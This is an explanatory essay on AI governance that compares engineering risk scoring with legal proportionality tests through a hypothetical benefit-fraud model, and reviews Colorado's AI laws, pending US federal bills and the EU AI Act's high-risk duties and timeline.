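The quality of fundamental rights impact assessments will depend heavily on the method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a model template, and the Act requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire. Such guidance is needed because many of the people who develop or use high-risk AI systems don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk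 Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Developers have to consider fundamental rights under a different duty, the Act's requirement to have a risk management system for high-risk products. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and applies this definition to rights as well as to health and safety. Many lawyers object that the definition doesn't fit rights.

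### One case, two methods

An engineer judging a risk typically multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, then compares the result with a limit. A human rights lawyer asks whether an interference with a right is necessary and proportionate. These two methods can give very different answers, as in the case of the fraud model.

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people in the city receive benefits honestly. They include 500 members of an ethnic minority whose records often don't match because officials spell their names in several ways. The model treats mismatched records as a sign of fraud. Everyone it flags loses eight weeks of payments while the city investigates.

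| Group | Honest recipients | Wrongly flagged | Error rate | Weeks of payment lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 500 | 50 | 10% | 400 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 995 | 1% | 7,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,045 | about 1% | 8,360 |

The engineer divides 8,360 weeks by 100,000 people and gets an expected loss of about 0.08 weeks per person, or a little over half a day. If the company's limit is 0.1 weeks, the model passes.

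The company still has the budget for only one improvement. Better address matching would cut the majority's error rate from 1% to 0.9%, sparing about 100 people. Better name matching would cut the minority's rate from 10% to 1%, sparing 45 people. If the aim is to reduce total harm, the company should improve address matching, which would leave members of the minority more than ten times as likely as anyone else to lose their income by mistake.

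The lawyer starts from the EU Charter, Article 52(1), which sets the conditions for limiting a right. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, traces this test to the older European Convention on Human Rights in guidance for lawmakers (EDPS (2024)). The city, as a public body, has to pass it directly. The company feels the result because it can't sell a model that cities can't lawfully use. Applied to the fraud model, the test runs roughly as follows:

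1. **Legal basis.** A clear law must allow the city to screen people in this way.
2. **Legitimate aim.** Preventing fraud qualifies, since the Convention accepts "the economic well-being of the country" as a reason for limiting privacy.
3. **Effectiveness.** The model has to find fraud. If random checks find as much, the case for using it collapses. EDPS guidelines put this question near the start, together with the importance of the aim.
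4. **Necessity.** The city must not have a less intrusive way of achieving the same thing. It does have one, which is to keep paying people until a caseworker has checked the file.
5. **Balance.** The seriousness of the interference must not outweigh the importance of the aim.

The city fails the necessity test, and would fail it even if the model had wrongly flagged five people instead of 1,045. If the city changes its procedure and keeps paying, the lawyer would argue discrimination instead. The city would then need an objective justification for a tenfold difference in error rates, and inconsistent spelling by its own officials is unlikely to be enough.

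In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found, without calculating an error rate, that the law failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. The government had disclosed so little about the risk model that nobody could verify how it worked.

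### How much of the disagreement is real

Part of the gap comes from careless engineering. An engineer who calculated the risk separately for each group would find an expected loss of 0.8 weeks for the minority, eight times the company's limit, and the model would fail. Probability depends just as much on whether the company considers one person or the whole group. An honest member of the minority has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, but the model will almost certainly wrongly flag someone in the group. A company can get a low or a high score from the same facts, so it should have to state whose risk it is measuring.

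Even good engineering would leave other differences between the two methods. Engineers normally stop looking for improvements once a score is below the limit, or at least treat further work as less urgent, while the necessity test requires looking for a less harmful alternative however low the score. The methods also treat benefits differently. A patient may reasonably accept a medicine's side effects in the hope of getting well, but with the fraud model, taxpayers gain while 1,045 innocent people lose eight weeks of income. Prinzie makes this point in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded forum about standards, using the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly rejects from a course. The system's benefits to others typically can't compensate for infringing that student's right to education. Prinzie observed that there are established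 methods for deciding how much risk to health or safety is acceptable, but not for rights, and asked readers to suggest some. The one reply sensibly recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving the people affected, but it didn't offer a method for setting a limit.

The lawyer's method also has a serious weakness. It gives developers no numerical threshold to test a system against before release, and a court may not decide whether the system is lawful until years later. The SyRI judgment came about six years after the law behind the system took effect.

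The AI Act mixes the approaches. Its definition of a "serious incident", which the draft risk standard copies, includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. It also includes any infringement of the legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the harm is not serious.

### Annex C and the attempt to join the methods

The draft standard prEN 18228 is meant to help developers meet the Act's risk management duty. The standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026. It builds on "product-safety-focused risk management" and defines risk as engineers do, by probability and severity. It requires developers to set objective criteria for when a risk is acceptable, but lets them decide what level is acceptable.

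Annex C, about five pages long, covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to establish "risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences". The phrase combines legal and engineering terms. In law, an "interference" is an act that limits a right and therefore needs justifying. In engineering, "risk acceptability criteria" are the conditions under which the risk left after safeguards counts as acceptable.

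They could be combined by using legal reasoning to set the limits and engineering to test whether the product stays within them. For the fraud model, a company might decide with its lawyers that no payment may be stopped without human review, and that no ethnic group's error rate may exceed another's by more than a stated margin. A breach of either condition would be unacceptable however low the average risk. Engineers could test for both before release, and the company could show the results to an authority.

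However, Annex C is "informative", meaning that a company can comply with the standard without following its guidance. Two companies could set very different limits for the same kind of fraud model and both comply.

Gornet and Maxwell think the whole approach relies too much on standards. EU product law uses the CE mark to show that a product meets its requirements, and before the AI Act the mark had never attested to compliance with fundamental rights. They argue that no standard can certify such compliance, because whether something violates a right depends too much on context and a judge has to decide. In the fraud case, the same software might be lawful in a city that keeps paying people during an investigation and unlawful in one that doesn't, so the developer can't determine on its own whether the software is lawful.

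The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law, though it relied on limited public information and a small number of experts. Those who check products also face an unfamiliar task because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes, no other EU product standards of this type have to cover fundamental rights.

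Defenders reply that rights law has always involved balancing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible and even intertwined. It reads the "combination" of probability and severity in the Act's definition of risk as calling for a balancing analysis like the one courts use. It also acknowledges that a very severe but extremely improbable harm has a low expected risk, yet the Act treats some impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability. This defence is persuasive, but it succeeds by giving up the simple multiplication of probability by severity, which was the critics' main target.

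Other defenders keep the calculation and add a legal step after it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes estimating the size of a risk from its likelihood and severity, then weighing the system's benefits against its harms in that setting. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) want assessors to build realistic scenarios, because the Act sorts systems into broad categories by area of use and lacks a clear method for judging a concrete case. Scenarios would help with the fraud model, since an assessor who imagined a family with mismatched records would probably notice the problem the average hid.

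Under either proposal, it still matters who weighs a product's benefits against other people's rights, because a company has an obvious stake in the result when it judges its own product, and a judge has none. Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can encourage good practice, and a developer who tests error rates by group will harm fewer people than one who waits for a lawsuit. But a CE mark on the fraud model would show only that the company had met the AI Act's requirements for the product. A family that lost its payments could still sue the city for discrimination, and the court would decide for itself whether the city had violated the family's rights.

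## Choosing the form of a legal duty

A legislature can control how fast people drive by setting a limit of 100 km/h, or by requiring drivers to go at a reasonable speed and letting courts decide afterwards who went too fast. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty to drive reasonably an open standard, which is different from the technical standards that bodies such as ISO publish.

To stop AI hiring tools from discriminating, lawmakers could specify a test that every tool must pass, or require developers to take reasonable care and leave courts to decide what that means.

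### When a precise rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules and open standards by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. It costs less to use, because the people who must obey it and the courts that apply it don't each have to work out the answer themselves. Doing the research once and writing a rule is therefore cheaper when a situation comes up thousands of times, but most of that research is wasted when the situation rarely comes up.

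Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise test for hiring tools costs $5 million to research and write, and each developer then spends $10,000 checking that its tool passes. A duty of reasonable care costs $500,000 to enact, but each developer spends $40,000 on lawyers and experts to find out what it requires. The test costs $4.5 million more to write but saves each developer $30,000, so it is cheaper overall once more than 150 developers have used it.

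AI produces many similar cases, which favours rules. Thousands of employers, for example, screen applicants with similar software. But the technology changes fast, and a rule about software that scores CVs may make no sense for an AI agent that interviews candidates. Whether a rule costs less than an open standard depends on how many times people can use it before somebody has to rewrite it. If 100 developers a year use the rule and it lasts five years, it costs $10 million in total, against $20.5 million for the standard. If it lasts only one year, it costs $6 million, against $4.5 million.

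This suggests writing rules for the parts of a duty that don't depend on the technology, such as how long a company must keep its records or how soon it must explain a rejection. An open standard is better suited to testing a model for dangerous abilities, at least until the testing methods are established.

Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A start-up that can't afford a lawyer will guess at the meaning of "reasonable care". An open standard like this also lets a company exaggerate the cost of a safeguard and argue that leaving it out was reasonable, because companies know much better than regulators what safeguards cost. Rules, however, prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, because rule-makers can't foresee every case.

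Precise rules can also be hard to agree on. A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said that a reportable incident still had no settled definition four years later. It warned that AI bills using the phrase "critical safety incident" could run into the same problem.

### Open standards for the most advanced models

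Rules go out of date fastest for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones now in use. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin with high-level requirements, such as that these systems "should be safe and secure", and make them more specific over time. The paper calls these requirements "principles", but they are binding duties, so they are open standards in the terms used above. A rule on the same subject might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

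Schuett and colleagues think a legislature can take different approaches to different safety practices. For each practice, they ask how specific the requirement could be at most and who should specify it. Some requirements could be rules from the start. For the rest, they want regulators and outside parties to monitor developers' compliance closely, and governments to build up their expertise urgently.

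Their case rests on seven assumptions, which they list openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
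- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The assumption about regulators' judgement looks the weakest. An official deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate needs much of the knowledge needed to write a rule, and has to argue with a company that knows more. A regulator without that knowledge will probably accept whatever the company already does.

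Campaigners share this worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's incidents with AI agents. They argued that the government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards, and called for compulsory independent audits. These demands are compatible with starting from general requirements, provided that someone other than the developer decides whether the developer has met them.

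### Six forms of duty

A legislature must also decide whether the duty concerns an act, a result, a level of care, a procedure, a piece of information or a permission. Colorado's two AI laws, passed in 2024 and 2026, contain examples of five of these forms. The MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Senate, contains an example of the sixth.

| Form | Example | Cost to write | Cost to follow | Cost to prove broken |
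|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Colorado 2026: no contract terms that shift liability for discrimination | Low if the act is easy to describe | Low: leave the term out | Low: read the contract |
| Outcome | Colorado's discrimination laws, with liability that the 2026 law divides by fault | Low | Hard to predict | High: needs data on many decisions |
| Reasonable care | Colorado 2024: avoid algorithmic discrimination | Low | High: lawyers and experts | High: experts disagree about what was reasonable |
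| Required process | Colorado 2026: human review of a bad decision | Medium | Staff time for each request | Medium: records show the steps, not the thinking |
| Disclosure | Colorado 2026: developers' documents for deployers | Medium | Fairly low | Low if a document is missing, higher if it is misleading |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | High: needs tests and people to run them | High: testing and delay | Low: the company released without approval |

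Colorado bans contract terms that make customers cover a developer's losses if its tool discriminates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A powerful developer might otherwise impose such a term on every customer. The term is void, so a court ignores it. Bans work well when lawmakers can describe the act precisely and are confident that nearly every instance is harmful, which is why even the EU AI Act bans only a short list of practices.

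An outcome duty prohibits a result and leaves the company to work out how to avoid it. State laws already prohibit discrimination in areas such as employment. Colorado's 2026 law adds that if an AI tool contributed to unlawful discrimination, the developer and deployer share liability according to their fault. A developer generally isn't liable if the deployer used the tool outside its intended or documented purposes. Outcome duties suit cases where regulators don't know which safeguards work. But liability comes only after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the victims.

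A duty of reasonable care lets an authority act before anyone proves that a product has harmed people. The duty also adapts to new knowledge. If someone invents a better test for bias, a careful company will start using it without waiting for the legislature. But to prove a breach, the authority has to establish what a careful company would have done, and a young industry may have few careful companies to compare with.

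Required processes are easier to check. Under Colorado's 2026 law, someone who gets a bad decision can ask for a "meaningful" human review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision and enough information about the tool. They must also consider the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the software. An official can check the training record in minutes, but can't easily show that a reviewer who agreed with the software 99 times out of 100 was deferring to it. The law also requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is an open standard.

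A disclosure duty interferes least with the product. Developers in Colorado will have to give deployers documents describing an AI tool's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations and risks, and how to monitor it. They will not have to reveal source code or trade secrets. A developer can still sell a mediocre tool if it discloses the tool's flaws, so the duty protects people only if deployers read the documents and act on them.

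### Approval before release, and the bills in Congress

Medicines regulators have long required approval before sale, but no US federal law requires it for AI models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would create a full licensing system for advanced models, with independent organisations verifying their safety. Three months earlier, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require independent monitoring of every company.

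The bill is very unlikely to pass in its present form, if only because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Schiff would have to introduce it again.

Two rival proposals would let the government block dangerous models without requiring a licence for each one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use, and would require models to meet government safety standards. It would also impose an outcome duty by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety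 Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the government is slow, because a model that needs a licence stays off the market until the government acts, while one that the government must step in to block can be released in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in an earlier proposal, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The evaluations would therefore have been effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. A licensing agency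 would need them just as much, because companies would blame it for every delay and press it to approve models without proper tests.

Congress has also considered weaker forms. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The proposal would have let the government block some models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. A month later, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

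It is too early to say whether any of these bills will become law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The biggest change for the states is that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so state choices such as Colorado's would still apply. The Senate draft would have overridden such laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Rep. Obernolte co-led, also promised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in the words of one supporter quoted by his office.

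### How Colorado replaced one form with another

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It applied to "high-risk" systems used in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects them because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell the attorney general if they discovered discrimination.

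Colorado's law tried to make "reasonable care" more predictable by offering companies some of the certainty of a rule in return for following a process. If a company carried out the law's specific duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Deployers could base their risk programmes on the NIST framework. A company that found and fixed a violation through its own testing also had a defence if it otherwise followed that framework or a comparable one.

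Governor Jared Polis signed the law but complained of its "complex compliance regime" and set up a group to propose changes. Attempts to rewrite it failed in 2025, though a special session that August postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued to stop it. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, before any company had to comply with the original.

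The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Suppose a lender uses such software to score a loan application:

1. The lender tells the applicant that it uses the software and how to get more information.
2. If it refuses the loan, or offers much worse terms that put the loan out of reach, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it.
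3. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human review.
4. The lender and the developer keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, a company normally gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement.

Supporters of the repeal thought, with some reason, that the first law was too complicated and burdensome. A lender with 60 employees would have had to run a risk programme for a credit model that it had bought from a large company and couldn't inspect. It would also have depended on an attorney general's later view of what was reasonable. The new duties mostly require a company to send a notice, answer a request or keep a file, which a small business can plan for.

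*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements: the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It adds that many industries likely to use this software are exempt, and that people can't sue under the law when a company violates their rights. The exemptions do cover most health care providers and many insurers, and the law entirely excludes some fraud prevention tools, possibly including a benefit-fraud model. Because the first law never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or how much it would have cost.

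The lawsuit could still delay the new law. xAI argued that parts of the 2024 law violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on its side. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. The court then barred the attorney general's office from even opening an investigation into violations of the old law or its replacement that occur before the 14th day after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As of May 2026, xAI had signalled that it would file a new request, which was due by 11 June. EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because the legislature had removed many of the provisions xAI was challenging.

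### What happened to fairness

The 2024 law turned the principle of fairness into a duty to look for discrimination and prevent it. The 2026 law mostly serves other principles, transparency and the chance to contest a decision, which are valuable in themselves. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant because it mixed up their records with those of someone with the same name, the applicant is better off under a law that makes the lender explain the decision and correct the mistake.

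Explanations, data corrections and human review are a poor substitute for testing, because discrimination often shows up only across many decisions. A woman whom the software rejects might read the explanation, find no errors in her data and get a human review that confirms the result, and still have no way of knowing that the software rejects women twice as often as men with similar finances. The new law doesn't require anyone to compare those rates. It requires developers to document the risks they know about, so a developer that never tests for bias has less to disclose.

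Colorado's discrimination laws still apply, and a developer that expects to share the liability has a reason to test its product. The records that companies must keep could also help a victim prove a case. But victims have to suspect discrimination before they sue, and under the 2026 law their own rejection may be the only sign of it they have.

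## What the EU AI Act requires of developers

Unlike Colorado, the EU has kept its duties to look for and prevent discrimination, but has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. The AI Act will then require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check training data, document their work, design the product so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale.

### How a system becomes high-risk

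A system can become high-risk through EU product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses.

The product route uses Annex I of the Act, which lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. The AI system is still high-risk if the manufacturer skips the check this way.

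The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that adjusts how a household gas appliance burns fuel. Although its purpose is to save energy, the software is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. It is therefore high-risk if the appliance requires a third-party check. Software that only plans heating around a family's habits is not high-risk, because a fault could at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

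The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to include much the same distinction. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as factory robots, into a group of products to which the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

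Annex III lists the uses, which fall under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, though the European Commission can amend the list under certain conditions. The Commission's *AI Act* page includes software that sorts CVs for a recruiter as an example.

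Software that rates companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is not on the list of high-risk uses, because the entry on credit covers only the scoring of people. The European Commission interprets the entry as excluding this software even if it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan, since the company is the main beneficiary. Software that scored the same owner for a personal mortgage would be high-risk.

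A high-risk hiring tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter approves each result, because the classification depends on what the developer intends the tool for. Developers also can't avoid the classification by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together.

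Article 6(3) does exempt systems on the list that pose no significant risk. To qualify, a system must do no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepare for an assessment

A tool that puts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks. A tool that recommends whom to interview would not, because specific recommendations go beyond preparation, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their reliability or performance at work.

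The developer decides whether its own product is exempt. It must record its reasons before sale and register the product in an EU database, and an authority can ask to see the reasons. Self-assessment spares authorities from examining every harmless product, but it also gives the decision to a company that has an interest in finding that its product is exempt.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The guidelines can't settle a dispute, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

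### From seven requirements to nine articles

Nine articles of the Act contain most of the obligations for developers of high-risk systems. The quotations below come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Article | Expert Group requirement it takes up | What the developer must do | Words left open |
|---|---|---|---|
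| 9, risk management | Robustness and safety | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | "as far as technically feasible", "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10, data governance | Privacy and data governance; fairness | Check where data came from, look for gaps and bias, and deal with them | "sufficiently representative", "to the best extent possible" |
| 11, technical documentation | Accountability | Show in writing, before sale, how the system meets the requirements | "necessary information" |
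| 12, logging | Transparency; accountability | Build the system to record events automatically | "appropriate to the intended purpose" |
| 13, transparency | Transparency | Make the output understandable to deployers and supply instructions | "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14, human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
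| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness and safety | Reach and declare a level of accuracy, and withstand faults and attacks | "appropriate level", "as resilient as possible" |
| 17, quality management | Accountability | Write policies and procedures for 13 areas, from design to incident reports | "proportionate to the size" of the company |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Robustness and safety; accountability | Review experience from use and correct problems | "any necessary" action |

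Most of the phrases in the last column are open-ended legal standards. Article 15, for example, sets no minimum accuracy. It covers both exam-scoring software and software that helps a robot perform surgery, so a single figure would make little sense. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. The developer must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, but can't tell from the Act whether it is good enough. Technical standards should eventually fill some of this gap.

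The Act is more specific where lawmakers had a particular use in mind. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example through street cameras, its logs must record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. At least two trained people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

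### What became narrower and what dropped out

The Expert Group's requirements were for AI in general, while these nine articles apply only to high-risk systems. Several of the articles are also narrower than the requirements they address.

The Expert Group wanted people to be able to make informed decisions about AI systems, but Article 14 concerns only the people who oversee the system, usually the deployer's staff. The developer must enable them to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. When an employer uses such a system in hiring, a rejected applicant benefits only indirectly. Article 13 requires the developer to provide instructions for the employer but does not require an explanation for the applicant. The instructions must report how well the system works for particular groups only "when appropriate", so an employer might receive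 a single accuracy figure for all applicants.

The Act largely leaves privacy to existing data protection law, while Article 10 focuses on data quality. The Act even allows some extra use of sensitive data. A developer may process information such as people's ethnic origin if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

Article 9 of the final Act aims to reduce harm, and Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. In *Responsible AI*, Gonzalez Torres argued in 2023 that the Commission's proposed Act had lost two principles from the Expert Group's guidelines, fairness and the prevention of harm. That would be too harsh a judgment of the final text, but neither Article 9 nor Article 10 limits how differently the finished system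 may treat two groups.

The Act turns accountability mostly into requirements for internal organisation and record-keeping. The company must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what, and keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The Expert Group also wanted people harmed by AI to get redress, but none of the nine articles provides it.

Societal and environmental well-being dropped out of the requirements almost completely. Article 1 mentions environmental protection as one of the Act's aims, but Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer must therefore consider whether its hiring tool discriminates, but not how much electricity the tool uses or how the labour market would change if every employer bought it. The instructions must state the computing resources the system needs, which could help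 a buyer estimate its energy use, but no article in the table requires the developer to reduce that use.

A lawyer might argue that Article 9 covers environmental risks, because Article 1 lists environmental protection among the fundamental rights in the EU Charter. That would be an ambitious argument, since the rest of the high-risk requirements contain little about the environment. Serious environmental harm does count as a serious incident, so developers must have procedures for reporting it, even though Article 9 doesn't expressly require them to look for it beforehand.

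One likely reason for the omission is that product law applies to one product at a time. A single hiring tool has little effect on society or the climate, and any harm comes from thousands of systems together. This makes it hard to say what any one developer should have done differently, but it also means the Act's main requirements don't address some of AI's largest effects.

### How Article 9 decides what harm may remain

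Article 9 matters most of the nine, because it decides how much risk a product may still carry when it goes on sale. The Omnibus left its wording unchanged. For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the process on the European Commission's *Article 9* page would run roughly as follows:

1. The company sets up a documented risk management process and keeps it up to date throughout the system's life.
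2. It identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the software as intended. It might find that the software marks people down for gaps in their employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage.
3. It estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. An employer might, for instance, use the rankings to decide which existing staff to dismiss.
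4. It reduces the risks, starting with the design. It might retrain the software to ignore career gaps. For risks that it can't eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as an alert that sends doubtful cases to a recruiter. It also gives employers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. It tests the software before sale, against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
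6. It judges whether the residual risk, meaning the risk left after these safeguards, is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
7. After sale, it uses data from monitoring to look for risks that it missed, and returns to the earlier steps.

The company must also consider whether the software is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A company that already has to manage risks under another EU law can combine the two processes.

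Because Article 9 puts design changes before warnings, the company can't leave the penalty for career gaps in and put a warning in the manual if it can remove the penalty. It must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". That phrase doesn't mention cost, so read strictly it would require even very expensive changes. But the article also refers to risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce and to an "appropriate balance" between measures, so a company would surely argue that cost counts.

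The article is less clear about misuse. It requires developers to estimate the risks of misuse, but then states that their measures must address the risks from intended use. A later paragraph requires them to eliminate or reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, so it is safer for developers to address misuse too.

A bigger gap comes from Article 9(3), which limits the process to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. There is a good reason for the limit, since a software company can't control, for example, whether an employer lets rejected applicants appeal. But suppose nobody knows how to stop a company's video interview software from underrating applicants with speech impairments. Read literally, Article 9 would exclude this risk because no one can fix it, even though that is a good reason not to sell the product.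 An authority would probably resist this reading, because it would make the judgement about the overall residual risk nearly worthless.

Finally, Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who decides. In practice the developer decides first, because it runs the process. The article sets no scale or maximum for acceptable risk, and the draft European standard on risk management also lets developers choose the level. The requirement to set test thresholds in advance helps a little, because it stops a company from choosing a pass mark just below its results, but the company can still set a low one at the start.

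Irigoyen and colleagues point out that AI risks are hard to assess even in good faith, because they depend on the technology, the scale and setting of its use, and the definition of risk. An authority can ask a company to show that it complied. The authority can easily prove a breach if the company skipped the tests, but it will have no figure in the Act to cite if the company carried out every step and accepted a risk that the authority considers too high.

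### What applies now and what comes later

The official record of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Omnibus amending the AI Act, gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 29 May as the adoption date, but that can't be right because the European Parliament (2026) didn't adopt its position until 16 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and came into force three days later.

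| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most of the chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking duties for content generators that were on the market before August |
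| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The obligations dated up to 2 December 2026 already apply, even to developers whose high-risk duties are a year or more away. The newest ban covers apps whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The developer of an ordinary image generator therefore has to take precautions against misuse, whether or not the product is high-risk.

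The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level. A company that offers a reasonable course has probably done enough, even if some employees learn little from it.

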